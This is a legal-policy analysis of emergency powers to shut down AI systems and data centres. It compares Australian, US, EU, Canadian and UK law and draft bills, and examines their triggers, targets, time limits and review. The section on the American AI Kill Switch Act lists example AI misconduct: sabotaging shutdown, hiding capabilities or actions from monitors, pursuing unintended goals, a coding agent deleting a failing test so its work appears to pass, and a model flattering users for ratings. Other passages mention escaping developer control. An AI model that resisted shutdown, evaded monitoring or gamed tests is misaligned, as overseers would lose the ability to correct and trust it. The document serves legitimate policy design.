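The same Act also contains a slower power. Under section 32, the minister can direct an infrastructure company where there is a risk to security, even if no incident has occurred. But the minister must first have a formal adverse assessment from the security service, be satisfied that officials have tried to negotiate in good faith, and normally allow 28 days for comments. The Act therefore requires more procedure for the less urgent power, and a drafter could do the same with two separate AI powers.

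### Whether Part 3A reaches data centres and AI

A data centre is critical infrastructure under the Act only if its operator uses it wholly or primarily to handle "business critical data" for a government body or another critical infrastructure company, and knows that it does so. A site that only trains models for an AI company would probably not qualify.

This matters less than it seems, because the minister can direct more companies than the definition covers. Once an incident affects any critical asset, the minister can direct the operator of another asset in an infrastructure sector, and data storage and processing is one of those sectors. If somebody attacks a major hospital from rented machines in a commercial data centre, the hospital is the affected asset and the minister can direct the data centre operator. Clause 43 of the British Bill leaves that case unclear. An asset outside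 Australia does not count as critical infrastructure, apart from certain satellites and undersea cables, so damage to a foreign hospital would not be enough to allow a direction.

The Act fits AI less well. A cyber security incident requires unauthorised access, modification or impairment, and whether something is "unauthorised" depends on what a person was entitled to do. If an AI agent goes wrong while using access that its operator gave it, there has been no obvious unauthorised access. Nicholls argued in *Submission on the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 review* that AI services fall outside the Act's explicit coverage. Slay's (2026) *Independent Review of the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* found that most of those consulted thought the Act unready for emerging threats such as AI.

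The government responded with a consultation paper from the Department of Home Affairs, *Streamlining and Modernising the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* (2026), which closed for comments on 31 July. The lawyers Bloch, Rountree and colleagues write in *SoCI Act 2.0* (2026) that the proposals would extend the definition to an authorised AI system that is "compromised, manipulated or materially uncontrolled" and causes cyber-related harm. Ordinary software faults and model errors would not be covered. The department accepts that companies will need guidance on telling the two apart, which may be hard during an incident.

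Bloch and colleagues say that the change would lower the threshold for government intervention. That is right for the power to send in the Signals Directorate, which requires a cyber security incident. The change would make less difference to action directions, which have not required one since 2024.

The paper also proposes defining data centres by their computing capacity instead of their customers, and suggests a minimum of one megawatt. Commercial sites typically run from 15 megawatts to well over 100, so nearly all of them would qualify. But an operator can at least check its capacity in advance, without asking what its customers store.

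### The American power over the electricity grid

The U.S. Congress (2015) added section 215A to the Federal Power Act. The section allows the Energy Secretary to order emergency measures during a "grid security emergency", which exists when two conditions have been met or are in imminent danger of being met. First, there must be a malicious act using electronic communication, an electromagnetic pulse, a geomagnetic storm (a disturbance of the Earth's magnetic field by the sun) or a direct physical attack. Second, that event must significantly harm the reliability of critical electricity infrastructure.

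A closed list of causes makes clear what qualifies, but one written before AI agents existed may not cover them. If a model damaged grid software while pursuing a goal that nobody intended, lawyers would have to argue over whether there was a "malicious act". To cover loss of control, drafters should avoid terms that depend on someone's bad intent.

Under the current regulations (eCFR), the President declares an emergency by giving the Secretary of Energy a written directive or determination identifying it. The Secretary may then issue whatever orders are necessary "in the judgment of the Secretary", with or without notice or a hearing. The statute calls for consultation with the industry and other agencies as far as the urgency permits. Utility Dive reported that the procedural rule from the U.S. Department of Energy (2018) lets the Secretary act without the department's emergency council.

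An order lasts at most 15 days. The Secretary can reissue it for up to 15 days at a time, but only if the President makes a new written determination for each period. The President must also promptly notify the relevant committees of Congress and give them the justification.

If the federal energy regulator finds that a company prudently incurred substantial costs in obeying an order, and cannot reasonably recover them through its normal prices, the regulator must provide another way to recover them. Where the order protects the supply to a critical defence site, the site's owner or operator pays the full extra cost. A company can ask the department to reconsider an order and then go to a federal appeals court, but the order generally stays in force meanwhile.

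The same Act also contains a more loosely worded power. Section 202(c) lets the Energy Secretary temporarily control the operation of the electricity system in an emergency. It lists shortages and sudden demand as grounds but also allows for "other causes", and it needs no declaration by the President. In May 2025 the Energy Department used it to stop a Michigan utility from retiring the J.H. Campbell power plant, and renewed the order when it expired. *The President and the Power Grid*, a 2026 essay in the *Michigan Law Review*, opens with this case and treats such orders as part of a shift of power over the grid from expert agencies to the president, at heavy cost to consumers. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026) says the administration's actions have raised questions about how the section will be used in future.

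Most people would not call the planned retirement of a plant an emergency, whatever the merits of keeping it open. The comparison suggests that a short time limit provides little protection if the official who made the order can renew it alone and define the grounds for renewal.

### European powers over AI products and platforms

The EU's AI Act mostly treats an AI system as a product, so its strongest powers resemble those for dangerous toys or machinery. Article 79 has applied since 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 79*). Under it, a national market surveillance authority, the body that checks products on sale, evaluates a system when it has "sufficient reason to consider" that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 79*).

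If the authority finds that the system breaks the Act, it orders the operator to fix, withdraw or recall it by a deadline of no more than 15 working days. If the operator does not do enough, the authority must itself restrict, prohibit, withdraw or recall the system as a provisional measure, and notify the European Commission and other member states. The Commission and those states have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a practice that the Act bans outright.

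Recall can amount to a shutdown, because the Act defines it to include disabling a system that customers already use. But the standard procedure is too slow for an emergency. The EU's general market surveillance regulation, which also covers AI systems, provides a more direct route to withdrawal when a product presents a serious risk.

Article 82 lets the authority require the operator of a dangerous high-risk system to remove the risk, even if the system obeys every rule. Any shutdown clause needs a similar power, since a model could become dangerous in a way that no regulator foresaw. Article 82 also matters because the main route depends on finding a breach. The Council of the European Union has worked in 2026 on amendments to the rules for high-risk systems, and if the EU narrows or postpones those rules, authorities will have fewer breaches to find.

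Article 93 covers general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots and agents. It lets the European Commission request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer ignores a request, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can ask for risk-reduction measures only if its evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models. Oddly, that condition does not apply to a request to withdraw the model, where the only stated test is the general requirement that it be "necessary and appropriate". General EU law on proportionality would still limit the Commission, but a drafter should put the strictest condition on the most drastic measure, as Australia did.

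Article 36 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, gives the Commission a crisis power. A crisis exists where extraordinary circumstances lead to a serious threat to public security or public health in the EU or a significant part of it. If a board of national regulators recommends it, the Commission can require very large platforms and search engines to assess whether their services contribute to the threat, and to take measures against it. The measures must be strictly necessary, justified and proportionate. They can last up to three months, with an extension of up to three more, and the Commission must publish its decision.

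The platform chooses the specific measures, and the Commission can require it to reconsider them if they do not work. This protects free expression, since officials cannot dictate which posts to remove. For AI, this approach would let engineers find a narrower fix than the one a minister had in mind. It would be a poor choice in the hours after a model escaped its developer's control, because the developer's judgement would be part of what had failed.

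### Canada's one-sentence power

Canada came closest to a power written specifically for AI. In June 2022 the government introduced a bill that included the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. Clause 17 of the Act would have let a minister order a person responsible for a "high-impact system" to stop using it or making it available. The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that the system's use gave rise to "a serious risk of imminent harm". The bill lapsed when the session of Parliament ended in January 2025.

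The clause is easy to understand, and its condition concerns the AI system itself, so it can be met without a damaged power station or a hostile hacker. "Reasonable grounds to believe" is also an objective standard, which a court can check against the evidence more easily than it can check whether a minister was satisfied.

The short clause set no time limit and did not require consulting the company or trying a milder measure first. The bill left the definition of high-impact systems to regulations. It defined "harm" as physical or psychological harm to an individual, damage to an individual's property, or economic loss to an individual. A serious risk to one person's savings might therefore have been enough, while a threat to national security would have counted only through its effects on individuals.

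### What the conditions have in common and where AI differs

| Power | Trigger | Evidential standard | Time limit | Approval | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, action direction | Serious incident affecting critical infrastructure; company unwilling or unable to respond | Minister is "satisfied" | 20 days, renewable | Home Affairs minister personally | Courts, by a narrower route than usual; report to a parliamentary committee |
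| Australia, intervention request | As above, but a cyber incident that a direction would not resolve | Minister is "satisfied" | 20 days, renewable | Also the Prime Minister and Defence Minister | As above, plus a report by the agency to ministers |
| US, section 215A | Listed attack or solar storm with significant effects on the grid | President's written determination; Secretary's judgment of what is necessary | 15 days, renewable on a new determination | President, then Energy Secretary | Rehearing, then a federal appeals court |
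| EU AI Act, Article 79 | AI system presents a risk and breaks the Act; operator fails to correct it | "Sufficient reason to consider" to begin; a finding of breach to order | None fixed | National authority | National courts; objections from other states or the Commission |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Withdrawal is "necessary and appropriate" | None stated for withdrawal | None fixed | European Commission | EU courts |
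| EU Digital Services Act, Article 36 | Serious threat to public security or health | None stated; measures must be strictly necessary | Three months, extendable by up to three | Commission, on the board's recommendation | EU courts; reports to Parliament and Council |
| Canada, clause 17 (lapsed) | Serious risk of imminent harm from a high-impact system | Reasonable grounds to believe | None | One minister | Federal Court |

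The Australian and American infrastructure powers mainly exist to keep infrastructure running, whereas a shutdown order deliberately stops a service. A grid order must protect or restore the reliability of the electricity supply, and Australia's examples of responding to an incident include restoring an asset's functions. Part 3A requires the minister to weigh the effects on the company and the asset, as well as the "consequences of compliance". That phrase is probably wide enough to cover the effects on a hospital that rents space in the same building. It would be safer for an AI statute to name such customers, because they may suffer most from the order.

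A trigger that depends on a damaged asset would also need adapting because, like clause 43, it would probably not cover a model that helped someone design a pathogen. Canada's clause would have covered that case, provided the harm was imminent.

The Australian "unwilling or unable" test assumes that the company and the government agree there is an incident. In a power cut, they usually will. In June, however, Anthropic and American officials looked at the same jailbreak and disagreed about whether it was dangerous. Under the Australian test, a company that honestly disagrees is hard to tell from one that is refusing to act. The formal security assessment in section 32 suggests a remedy: requiring a technical opinion from someone other than the minister. In an emergency, that opinion would have to be available within hours.

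Time limits need adapting too. A geomagnetic storm passes within days, whereas a dangerous model stays dangerous until somebody fixes it. A 15-day limit would still usefully force the government to review the evidence, but drafters of an AI statute should not assume that the emergency will have ended by then.

Cost recovery through electricity prices has no equivalent for AI companies, because no regulator sets their prices. Either the state would have to compensate the company or the company would bear the loss.

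Product recall works for AI only while the provider controls the running system. A company can disable a model on its own servers because it knows where the model is running, much as American mine inspectors can order people out of a mine because the danger is in a known place. A recall cannot reach downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

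## Choosing what can be shut down and who receives the order

A shutdown order works only on a system that somebody still controls, so a drafter has to match each target to a company that can shut it down. Targets range from one customer's account to an entire data centre.

| Target | Who can carry out the order | What stops | What keeps running | Who else is affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One user account | The company that runs the service | That customer's access | The model, for everyone else | Anyone who shares the account or uses software that relies on it |
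| An AI agent's access to tools | The organisation that deployed the agent, or the company that runs the tool | The agent's ability to send messages, run code or change records | The model, which can still answer questions | People who depend on the agent's work |
| One capability | The developer, or another company hosting the model | One function, such as web browsing, or answers on one subject | Everything else the model does | Legitimate users of that function, such as security researchers |
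| One model | The developer and every other company hosting a copy | All use of the model on their machines | The developer's other models, and any downloaded or stolen copies | Every customer, and every product built on the model |
| A developer's whole service | The developer, sometimes with its cloud suppliers | Outside access to all its models | Use inside the company, unless the order covers that too | All its customers, including those with no substitute ready |
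| A data centre | The operator of the building | Every computer inside | The same model in other data centres | Every other tenant, and their customers |

Ordering the shutdown of a narrow target affects fewer bystanders, but officials have to know where the danger is. Suspending an account works if the company has identified the person misusing the model, but it does little if that person opens ten more accounts. This may be why the AI Kill Switch Act also mentions suspending a "use pattern".

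An order to shut down an AI agent is often best addressed to the business using it rather than the developer. That business normally grants the agent its permissions and can withdraw them, while the developer may not know what the agent is connected to. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre already advises organisations to manage agents' access tightly and to be able to "pull the plug" on one that behaves unexpectedly, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*.

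Disabling one capability sounds precise, but the boundary can leak, as the Fable 5 jailbreak showed.

Stopping one model means finding every company that runs it. Cloud companies often sell access to other developers' models, so an order to the developer alone may leave copies running elsewhere.

A data centre operator may have little control over the computers in its building. Some operators rent out their own computers and can stop one customer's machines. Others provide only space, power and cooling to customers who bring their own equipment. These operators can cut a customer's power but usually can't see which programs are running, so they could not stop one model without stopping everything that customer does there. A-Team Insight, a trade publication on financial technology, warns that authorities who have not mapped these dependencies may have to choose between leaving a dangerous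 system running and disabling infrastructure that supports many unrelated services.

### How NC12 defines its targets

*Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (Sobel, 2026) names data centres and "AI systems used or deployed by a data centre" as its two targets.

The definition of an AI system is very broad and would include both a bank's fraud detector and a leading chatbot. It covers any machine-based system that can infer from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, or how to influence a physical or virtual environment, in pursuit of some objective.

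The words "used or deployed" narrow this considerably. NC12 defines them as "made available" either to a substantial number of individuals in the United Kingdom or to providers and operators of essential services. It gives no figure for a substantial number and sets no minimum level of capability.

This leaves out systems that few people use. A laboratory that has shown a new model only to its own staff has probably not made it available to a substantial number of people. The same is probably true of a criminal who runs a private copy of a model on rented machines in a British data centre, although this is close to one of the cases that Miotti gave for the amendment. Large data centres are essential services under the Bill, so a government lawyer could argue that a laboratory that owns one has made its model available to an operator of an essential service, namely itself, but this would be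 a strained argument to rely on in an emergency.

The omission also limits the power to close data centres, because NC12 uses the same definition to describe the emergency. If the system causing the harm is not "used or deployed", there is legally no emergency and the minister cannot close the data centre.

Once there is an emergency, however, the clause is surprisingly broad, because it does not require the data centre to be running the offending system. The regulations could therefore let a minister close any data centre, unless they included that requirement.

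NC12 is also vague about who receives the order. Only data centre operators have a duty to install equipment and rehearse, and some of them could not stop a particular model. In one place NC12 requires the minister to give notice to "the operator or provider", but it never defines "provider".

Lord Clement-Jones's version in the Lords, which Baroness Kidron also signed, fixes some of this. The text that UK Parliament printed in August changes the target to "AI systems deployed on a substantial scale", whether or not a data centre deploys them. Anyone who deploys such a system is defined as an "AI provider" and has the same duties as a data centre operator. A foreign company with many British users would be an AI provider wherever its computers were.

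The Lords version also extends the emergency to harm from any AI system "operating from data centres", which includes the laboratory's internal model and the criminal's private copy. But neither is deployed on a substantial scale, so the minister still could not order the shutdown of the model itself. The minister could only order the shutdown of the whole data centre, which would harm the most bystanders. A drafter could avoid this by allowing an order against any AI system causing the emergency, however few people use it.

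The same text has a smaller fault. As printed, the words "in the event of an AI security or operational emergency" apply only to the part about AI systems, so the regulations, read literally, could let a minister close a data centre when there was no emergency. This is presumably a mistake, since the explanatory statement applies the condition to both AI systems and data centres.

### Size thresholds and Baroness Kidron's test of importance

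The Bill mostly selects data centres by size, measured by "rated IT load", which is roughly the most electrical power a site can supply to its computers. The new rules apply to a data centre from 1 megawatt, or from 10 megawatts if the owner uses it only for its own computing.

NC12 uses the Bill's definition of a data centre but probably not these thresholds. The Bill defines a data centre separately from how large one must be to be regulated, so a minister could perhaps use NC12 to close a site too small for the other rules. Clause 43 applies only to regulated persons, so it does depend on the thresholds.

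Electrical load is easy to check, but it only roughly indicates how dangerous a site is. Training a leading model takes many megawatts. Running one takes far less, since a server with eight AI processors draws about 10 kilowatts and a few such servers can hold a large model. A 1-megawatt site can power about a hundred of these servers. Someone could therefore use a site well below the threshold to carry out a serious attack, though not to train a leading model.

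Baroness Kidron proposed adding a test of importance. Under her amendment, a data centre would also qualify "regardless of its rated IT load" if the communications regulator, Ofcom, thought that an incident there would probably have major effects on the economy or on everyday life. Ofcom would look in particular at the site's customers and how closely it is connected with essential services.

Kidron's test is a sensible way to decide which data centres need protecting, which is the Bill's main purpose, but it is less useful for choosing which ones a minister should be able to shut down. A small data centre that serves three hospitals would pass the test, although closing it would be especially harmful. A site of the same size that ran only a dangerous model, and had no other customers, might fail. A shutdown clause would need a test of how much harm the computers could do, and could separately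 treat passing Kidron's test as a reason for caution before closing a data centre.

Another of her amendments comes closer to what a shutdown clause needs. It would let the Information Commission or the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, extend the Bill to a smaller digital service provider whose service poses a risk "disproportionate to the size of the person".

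It is unclear whether AI companies count as providers of digital services. Kidron tabled a further amendment to find out whether the Bill's definition, which names search engines, includes large language models and chatbots. Drafters should settle this, because companies need to know before an emergency whether an order could apply to them.

### How the AI Kill Switch Act selects models and companies

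The *AI Kill Switch Act* (Lieu, 2026) selects targets mainly by financial criteria. An order can be given only to a company that qualifies as a "covered entity", and it can apply only to an AI system that qualifies as a "covered technology".

Under the bill, an AI system is a covered technology if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at the prevailing price of cloud computing in the United States. Because the bill uses a market price, a company cannot avoid coverage by training on chips it already owns. But if cloud computing gets cheaper, a model could fall outside the definition without becoming any less dangerous.

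The bill also leaves unclear whether to count the computing used to train an earlier model. This matters for distillation, because a copy trained on an expensive model's answers might have many of the original's abilities but cost far less than $100 million to train.

A company is a covered entity only if it meets all three of these conditions:

- It operates a covered technology, or a system that incorporates one.
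- It makes the technology available to a third party through a programmatic interface (a channel for other companies' software), a hosted service or a similar mechanism.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year.

These conditions can cover companies that have never trained a model. A software company whose product runs on another firm's model would qualify if the product earned enough. It could obey an order by disconnecting its product from the model, but it could not shut down the model itself.

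Smaller developers are mostly outside the bill. A start-up that spent $150 million on computing and earned $200 million from the resulting technology would have a covered technology but would not be a covered entity, so it could not receive an order. Because the revenue must come from "such technology", a huge company with little AI income could not receive one either.

On a strict reading, those words might not cover a developer for a model released in January until the following January, because the model earned nothing in the previous calendar year. A court would probably avoid this result by counting revenue from all the company's covered models together, but drafters could easily write that rule into the bill.

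A company that sells nothing is exempt, however capable the models it uses internally, so the likely gap is a well-funded laboratory that has not yet started selling. If a company already qualifies because of a public product, its unreleased models are probably covered too, since the bill requires it to be able to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity" and does not limit this to released models.

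The bill also exempts anyone who operates or provides a covered technology only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. This protects universities, but it might also exempt somebody who used a powerful model for a harmful, non-commercial private purpose.

Some of these gaps might not last, because the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), would have to update both definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that. The Secretary would have to consider the burden on small businesses, the need to cover work that could advance AI in areas such as cyber security or biological weapons, and what the models can do. Officials could therefore adjust Congress's initial limits as the technology changed, although they could not remove the non-commercial exemption. But the same officials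 would also issue the orders, so they could widen their own power without a new vote in Congress.

The bill has no fallback if a company refuses to act or its engineers have lost control of the system. An order cannot go to a data centre landlord, who could at least cut the power, unless the landlord is a covered entity. NC12 allows the building to be closed but is poorly designed for stopping one model. To cover both situations, a drafter would name the company running the model as the normal recipient, and allow an order to the data centre operator only if that company could not or would not act.

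### Open-weight models

However well a law defines the systems it covers, no order can recall the copies of an open-weight model that people have downloaded. An order could still slow the model's spread. It could require the developer to shut down its own service and stop offering the weights, websites that distribute the weights to remove them, and cloud companies to stop running the copies they host or recognise.

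As introduced, the AI Kill Switch Act might not cover a developer that only publishes its model's weights. The bill covers companies that provide a model through an interface, a hosted service or something similar, and offering a file to download is arguably none of these. A cloud company that earned enough from hosting the same model would still be covered. The bill's sponsors evidently had this problem in mind, because it requires the Secretary, when updating the definitions, to consider how companies make model weights available.

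NC12 would cover an open-weight model if a British data centre made it available to enough people, and closing the service would stop that copy. Smith thinks the developer of such a model could also become a "critical supplier" under the Bill, but that would impose legal duties on the developer without giving it control over copies of the model.

The only time a government can stop an open-weight model from spreading is before its release. Another of Kidron's amendments would have applied at that stage, requiring the AI Security Institute to approve certain AI products before anyone made them available in Britain. To win approval, a company would have had to show that its product could not do certain things, such as evade shutdown, copy itself or help terrorists attack critical infrastructure. It is very hard to prove that a model cannot do something. A foreign developer could also publish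 its weights on a foreign website, from which people in Britain could download them.

### Systems that run abroad

The British government used similar reasoning in September when it objected that people abroad could still develop or misuse a model blocked in Britain. Lloyd (2026), in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*, quotes the Cabinet Office as saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off".

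The facts about the industry support this. Smith notes that Britain has no general-purpose model developers of its own and depends on American and Chinese ones.

Blocking access could make matters worse, because British defenders would lose the model while foreign attackers kept it. Smith illustrates what defenders might lose with a case from October, when somebody used OpenAI's tools to find a security flaw in PHP, a programming language that experts estimate 70% of websites use.

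Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made a bleaker version of the argument in a comment that Slashdot relayed. He said switching off access in an emergency "will do little to protect you", because superintelligent systems built in the United States would overwhelm Britain anyway.

Sobel replies by imagining the dangerous system inside Britain. Pinsent Masons quotes him describing superintelligent AI developed there as "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres, under no one's command". A British order would matter then, and it might be enough if the system were confined to British machines.

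How likely it is depends on what people do in British data centres. If Smith is right about the industry, nobody seems close to developing such a system there. But foreign companies can run their models in Britain, and attackers can rent machines there. Sobel's example also reveals a flaw in his clause, NC12. It might not apply to a system still in development, because the system would not yet be available to a substantial number of people.

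A government can sometimes stop an AI agent from acting in Britain without shutting down the foreign model behind it. Suppose a British water company uses an agent whose model runs in Virginia, and the agent starts changing the settings on the company's pumps. The company can withdraw the agent's access to the pumps within minutes. A minister's order to do so would be addressed to a British company and concern British equipment, so the model's location would not matter.

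This is a good argument for a domestic power, but not necessarily for NC12. NC12 is about shutting down AI systems and data centres, and it does not clearly let a minister order a customer to disconnect. Clause 43 might already be enough, because it covers operators of essential services. A domestic power would not help against an attacker who broke in from abroad, since nobody in Britain would have given that attacker's agent its permissions.

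A third possibility is to order the foreign company itself to cut off British users, as the Lords version seems to allow. A company with staff, property or large sales in Britain would have good reason to obey. The order would help if the danger came from people using the model in Britain, or if the model were harming its own users. The government criticised this kind of blocking, and the criticism is right when the threat is a determined foreign attacker.

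Such an order could still miss part of the system. A-Team Insight notes that an AI application may depend on a chain of suppliers in several countries, so a domestic order may affect one supplier while the model, its backup or the software that manages it is abroad. An official would need to know the whole chain before deciding whether stopping the British part was worthwhile.

### What co-operation between governments would add

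The American order of June 2026 showed that the most effective switch is in the United States. NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence* criticises the order for cutting Britain off without warning. British ministers apparently had no say, and a British shutdown power would not have given them one.

Under an agreement between governments, Britain could ask the United States to stop a model that was attacking British systems from American machines, and the United States could warn Britain before withdrawing a model that British hospitals used. If a model ran in several countries, governments could issue their orders together, so that nobody could move the work to a data centre across a border. They could also share technical evidence, so that the second government would not have to start its investigation from scratch while the incident continued. If Kokotajlo is right about where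 superintelligence will come from, the American government's willingness to act matters far more to Britain than any British statute.

Neither NC12 nor the AI Kill Switch Act provides for requests from another government. The American bill would let officials investigate abroad as far as other laws allow. It also covers deaths and economic damage without requiring them to occur in the United States, so the Secretary could probably order an American company to stop a model that was harming people in Britain.

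Britain would find it harder to help other countries in the same way. Under NC12, an emergency requires a compromise of "relevant network and information systems", which appears to mean systems that the British rules cover. If a model in a London data centre attacked only French hospitals, a British minister might have no power to stop it, even if the French government asked. If Britain hopes to rely on other countries' orders, its law should at least let serious harm abroad count as grounds for an emergency when the system causing it runs on British machines.

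## Defining the event that permits an order

After choosing the targets, the drafter has to write the trigger, which is the event or situation required before a minister can give an order. Most triggers combine some of five elements: what has gone wrong, what part the AI system played, how serious the harm is, how soon it will occur, and whether milder measures have failed. Each element included makes the power harder to use, because officials have to establish it while the incident is still going on.

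Suppose a criminal uses a chatbot to help write malicious software, and the software disables a hospital's appointment system. If the law only requires AI to have played a part, a minister can order the chatbot to be shut down. If it also requires serious harm, the minister's power depends on whether patients are in danger or just have to rebook. If the shutdown must also be likely to help, the minister probably can't order it, because the software already exists and will run without the chatbot.

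### How NC12 defines an emergency

NC12 would let the minister act in an "AI security or operational emergency". Sobel defines this as a situation in which the minister has reasonable grounds to believe that there is a "security or operational compromise" of one or more relevant network and information systems, that the use or operation of an AI system caused or contributed to the compromise, and that the compromise poses a "catastrophic risk". Lord Clement-Jones's version in the Lords changes only which AI systems count.

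The compromise must already exist. Clause 43 of the Bill also covers the threat of a compromise, so in this respect ministers could use their ordinary national security power earlier than the power described as a last resort. The word "operational" suggests that the compromise need not involve hacking, so it would presumably count if an AI scheduling tool accidentally brought down a railway's signalling.

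NC12 does not define "relevant", so it is less clear whose systems it covers. Westminster Brief's transcript shows that two clauses on digital sovereignty, which MPs debated on the same day, defined the word to cover systems belonging to operators of essential services, certain digital and managed service providers, and critical suppliers. Those definitions applied only to their own clauses, but a court would probably read NC12 similarly.

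On that reading, NC12 would not cover some very expensive attacks. Onwurah told the Commons that the Bill's existing scope would not have affected the attacks on Marks & Spencer and Jaguar Land Rover. Another MP called the Jaguar Land Rover attack the costliest cyber incident in British history, at an estimated £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. A similar attack by an AI system would not be an emergency under NC12 unless it also compromised the systems of a regulated company, such as an IT supplier.

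Because NC12 requires a relevant system to have been compromised, it also excludes dangers that leave every computer working normally. Its list of harms includes "severe, large-scale harm to human life", but a model that helped somebody make a weapon would qualify only if it had also compromised a relevant system. The same is true of a model that had escaped its developer's control.

The clause is very broad about the AI system's part in the emergency. It applies "whether through autonomous or non-autonomous means", so it covers a person misusing a model as well as a model acting by itself. This breadth is a strength because the minister could stop an attack under NC12 without first finding out whether a person was behind it, which might take weeks. *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) notes that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in, and that AI agents are testing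 that assumption.

The clause is weak because the words "contributed to" set no minimum. If an attacker asks a chatbot to translate a fraudulent email, an AI system has contributed to the resulting compromise. Sobel's published explanation of the clause describes an emergency "caused by" AI, which is narrower, but it is not part of the clause and could at most help a court interpret it.

An MP in the same debate said that the National Cyber Security Centre deals with about four nationally significant incidents a week. Once attackers use AI as routinely as search engines, an AI system will have contributed to most such incidents. The causal test would then exclude few of them, and the power to order a shutdown would depend almost entirely on whether the compromise posed a catastrophic risk.

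NC12 defines a catastrophic risk as one with a "reasonable likelihood of causing or contributing to" any of three harms:

- large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or essential services
- significant degradation of the country's national security, defence or intelligence capabilities
- severe, large-scale harm to human life.

"Contributing to" appears twice, so an AI system need only contribute to a compromise that is reasonably likely to contribute to one of the harms. A court would probably accept less than an even chance as a reasonable likelihood. Each choice is defensible alone, but together they could allow an order against a system only remotely connected to the feared disaster.

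The list of harms is also uneven. It omits economic loss, but it could cover the theft of one intelligence agency's files, which might significantly degrade the agency's capabilities but which few people would call a catastrophe.

NC12 does not require a threat to be imminent, so it would allow a shutdown over one that was serious but slow. According to Hansard, the minister said at third reading that the Bill's powers would let the government respond to "imminent national security threats". But suppose a hostile state's hackers used an AI system to get into a water company's network, then waited there in case of a war. The compromise would pose a catastrophic risk, but the company might have months to remove the intruders. The minister could meanwhile shut down the AI system, or even a data centre.

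NC12 also does not require the minister to try or even consider milder measures first, although it calls the powers "last-resort powers". A court might take some notice of the name, and human rights law would in any case require an interference with a company's property to be proportionate. The government could also write the missing tests into the regulations, but NC12 would not oblige it to. In Australia, by contrast, the minister must be satisfied that no existing regulatory system could deal with the incident. If the sponsors want the powers to be a last resort, they should make that a condition of using them.

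### The four kinds of covered incident in the American bill

Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act lists four kinds of covered incident, any one of which is enough for an order. It has no general definition of an emergency.

| Covered incident | Harm required | A minor event that might qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down the technology | None | An agent delays its own shutdown for a minute to finish saving a file |
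| Conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes serious harm | At least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage | A fault costs each of 200 million users 50 cents |
| The technology hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | None | A model leaves a step out of the record that its monitor checks |
| A "loss-of-control scenario", in which the technology pursues a goal that the developer or operator did not intend | None | A coding agent deletes a failing test so that its work appears to pass |

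The bill has good reason to include three grounds that require no harm. A model that resists being shut down is alarming before anyone gets hurt, and a government that waits for harm may lose its chance to act. But the bill does not distinguish a model that disables its controls from one that merely behaves badly.

The loss-of-control ground is the widest. The bill's four examples include serious ones, such as a model that subverts its monitoring or gains unauthorised access to its own weights. But another example, altering "operational rules" without authorisation, could describe an agent that changes a setting in somebody's calendar. The examples follow the word "including", so they do not limit the definition, and any unintended goal outside testing might qualify. For instance, a lawyer could argue that a chatbot was pursuing an unintended goal every day if it had learned to flatter people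 because flattery earned it high ratings in training.

This wide ground also weakens the bill's harm threshold of ten deaths or $100 million in damage. If a model kills nine people in pursuit of a goal nobody intended, the Secretary of Homeland Security can treat the deaths as a loss of control, even though the threshold has not been met. The threshold still matters for ordinary errors. A model that miscalculates drug doses may be pursuing the goal its developer chose, but doing it badly. In that case the Secretary would have to wait until the harm reached the threshold.

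Under the bill, any order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, so a court would probably not uphold a complete shutdown over a deleted test. But the Secretary would still have the legal power to intervene in faults that software companies find and fix all the time.

This bill covers human misuse less clearly than NC12 does. If a criminal tells a model to attack a bank and it obeys, the user intended the attack but the developer presumably did not, so it would probably count as unintended conduct if it caused enough damage. If the operator itself planned the attack, the answer depends on how "unintended by a developer or operator" is read. The Secretary would argue that the phrase covers harm that either of them did not intend, and the company would reply that it covers only harm that neither intended.

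The concealment ground is hard to apply in practice because, while a model is successfully hiding a capability, nobody knows that a covered incident has occurred. The Secretary might learn of it only after the concealment had failed, from a better monitor or from the model's later behaviour. Proving that a model concealed an "intention" would be harder still, since researchers disagree about whether and how models have intentions.

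### An incident that "has occurred"

Before giving an order, the Secretary must determine that a covered incident "has occurred". The past tense matters little for resistance to shutdown or concealment, because these incidents warn of something worse. But when the incident is serious harm, the Secretary must wait for the harm to happen. If somebody were using a model to prepare a biological weapon, and the model was neither out of control nor hiding anything, the Secretary could not order the company to stop it until people had died.

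The past tense also makes the trigger too broad in one respect, because an incident that the company fixed last year has still occurred. The bill's reference to "immediacy" should prevent a drastic order in such a case, but the trigger does not require continuing danger.

The phrase "credible risk" appears in the part of the bill about the equipment and procedures companies must have. The Secretary would have to consider requiring companies to be able to take graduated measures, such as slowing a model down, when there is evidence of a credible risk of a covered incident. But the phrase is not in the emergency power, so a company might have to build controls for an approaching danger even though the Secretary would have no power to make it use them.

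Some public descriptions of the bill suggest that it covers harm that has not yet happened. The Office of Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), a news report on the congressman's website, describes emergency action against systems that "could cause catastrophic harm". Another article carried by his office refers to an "imminent or catastrophic-risk event". Members of Congress who relied on these descriptions would expect the Secretary to be able to prevent a disaster, but the bill's wording might allow an order only after one has happened.

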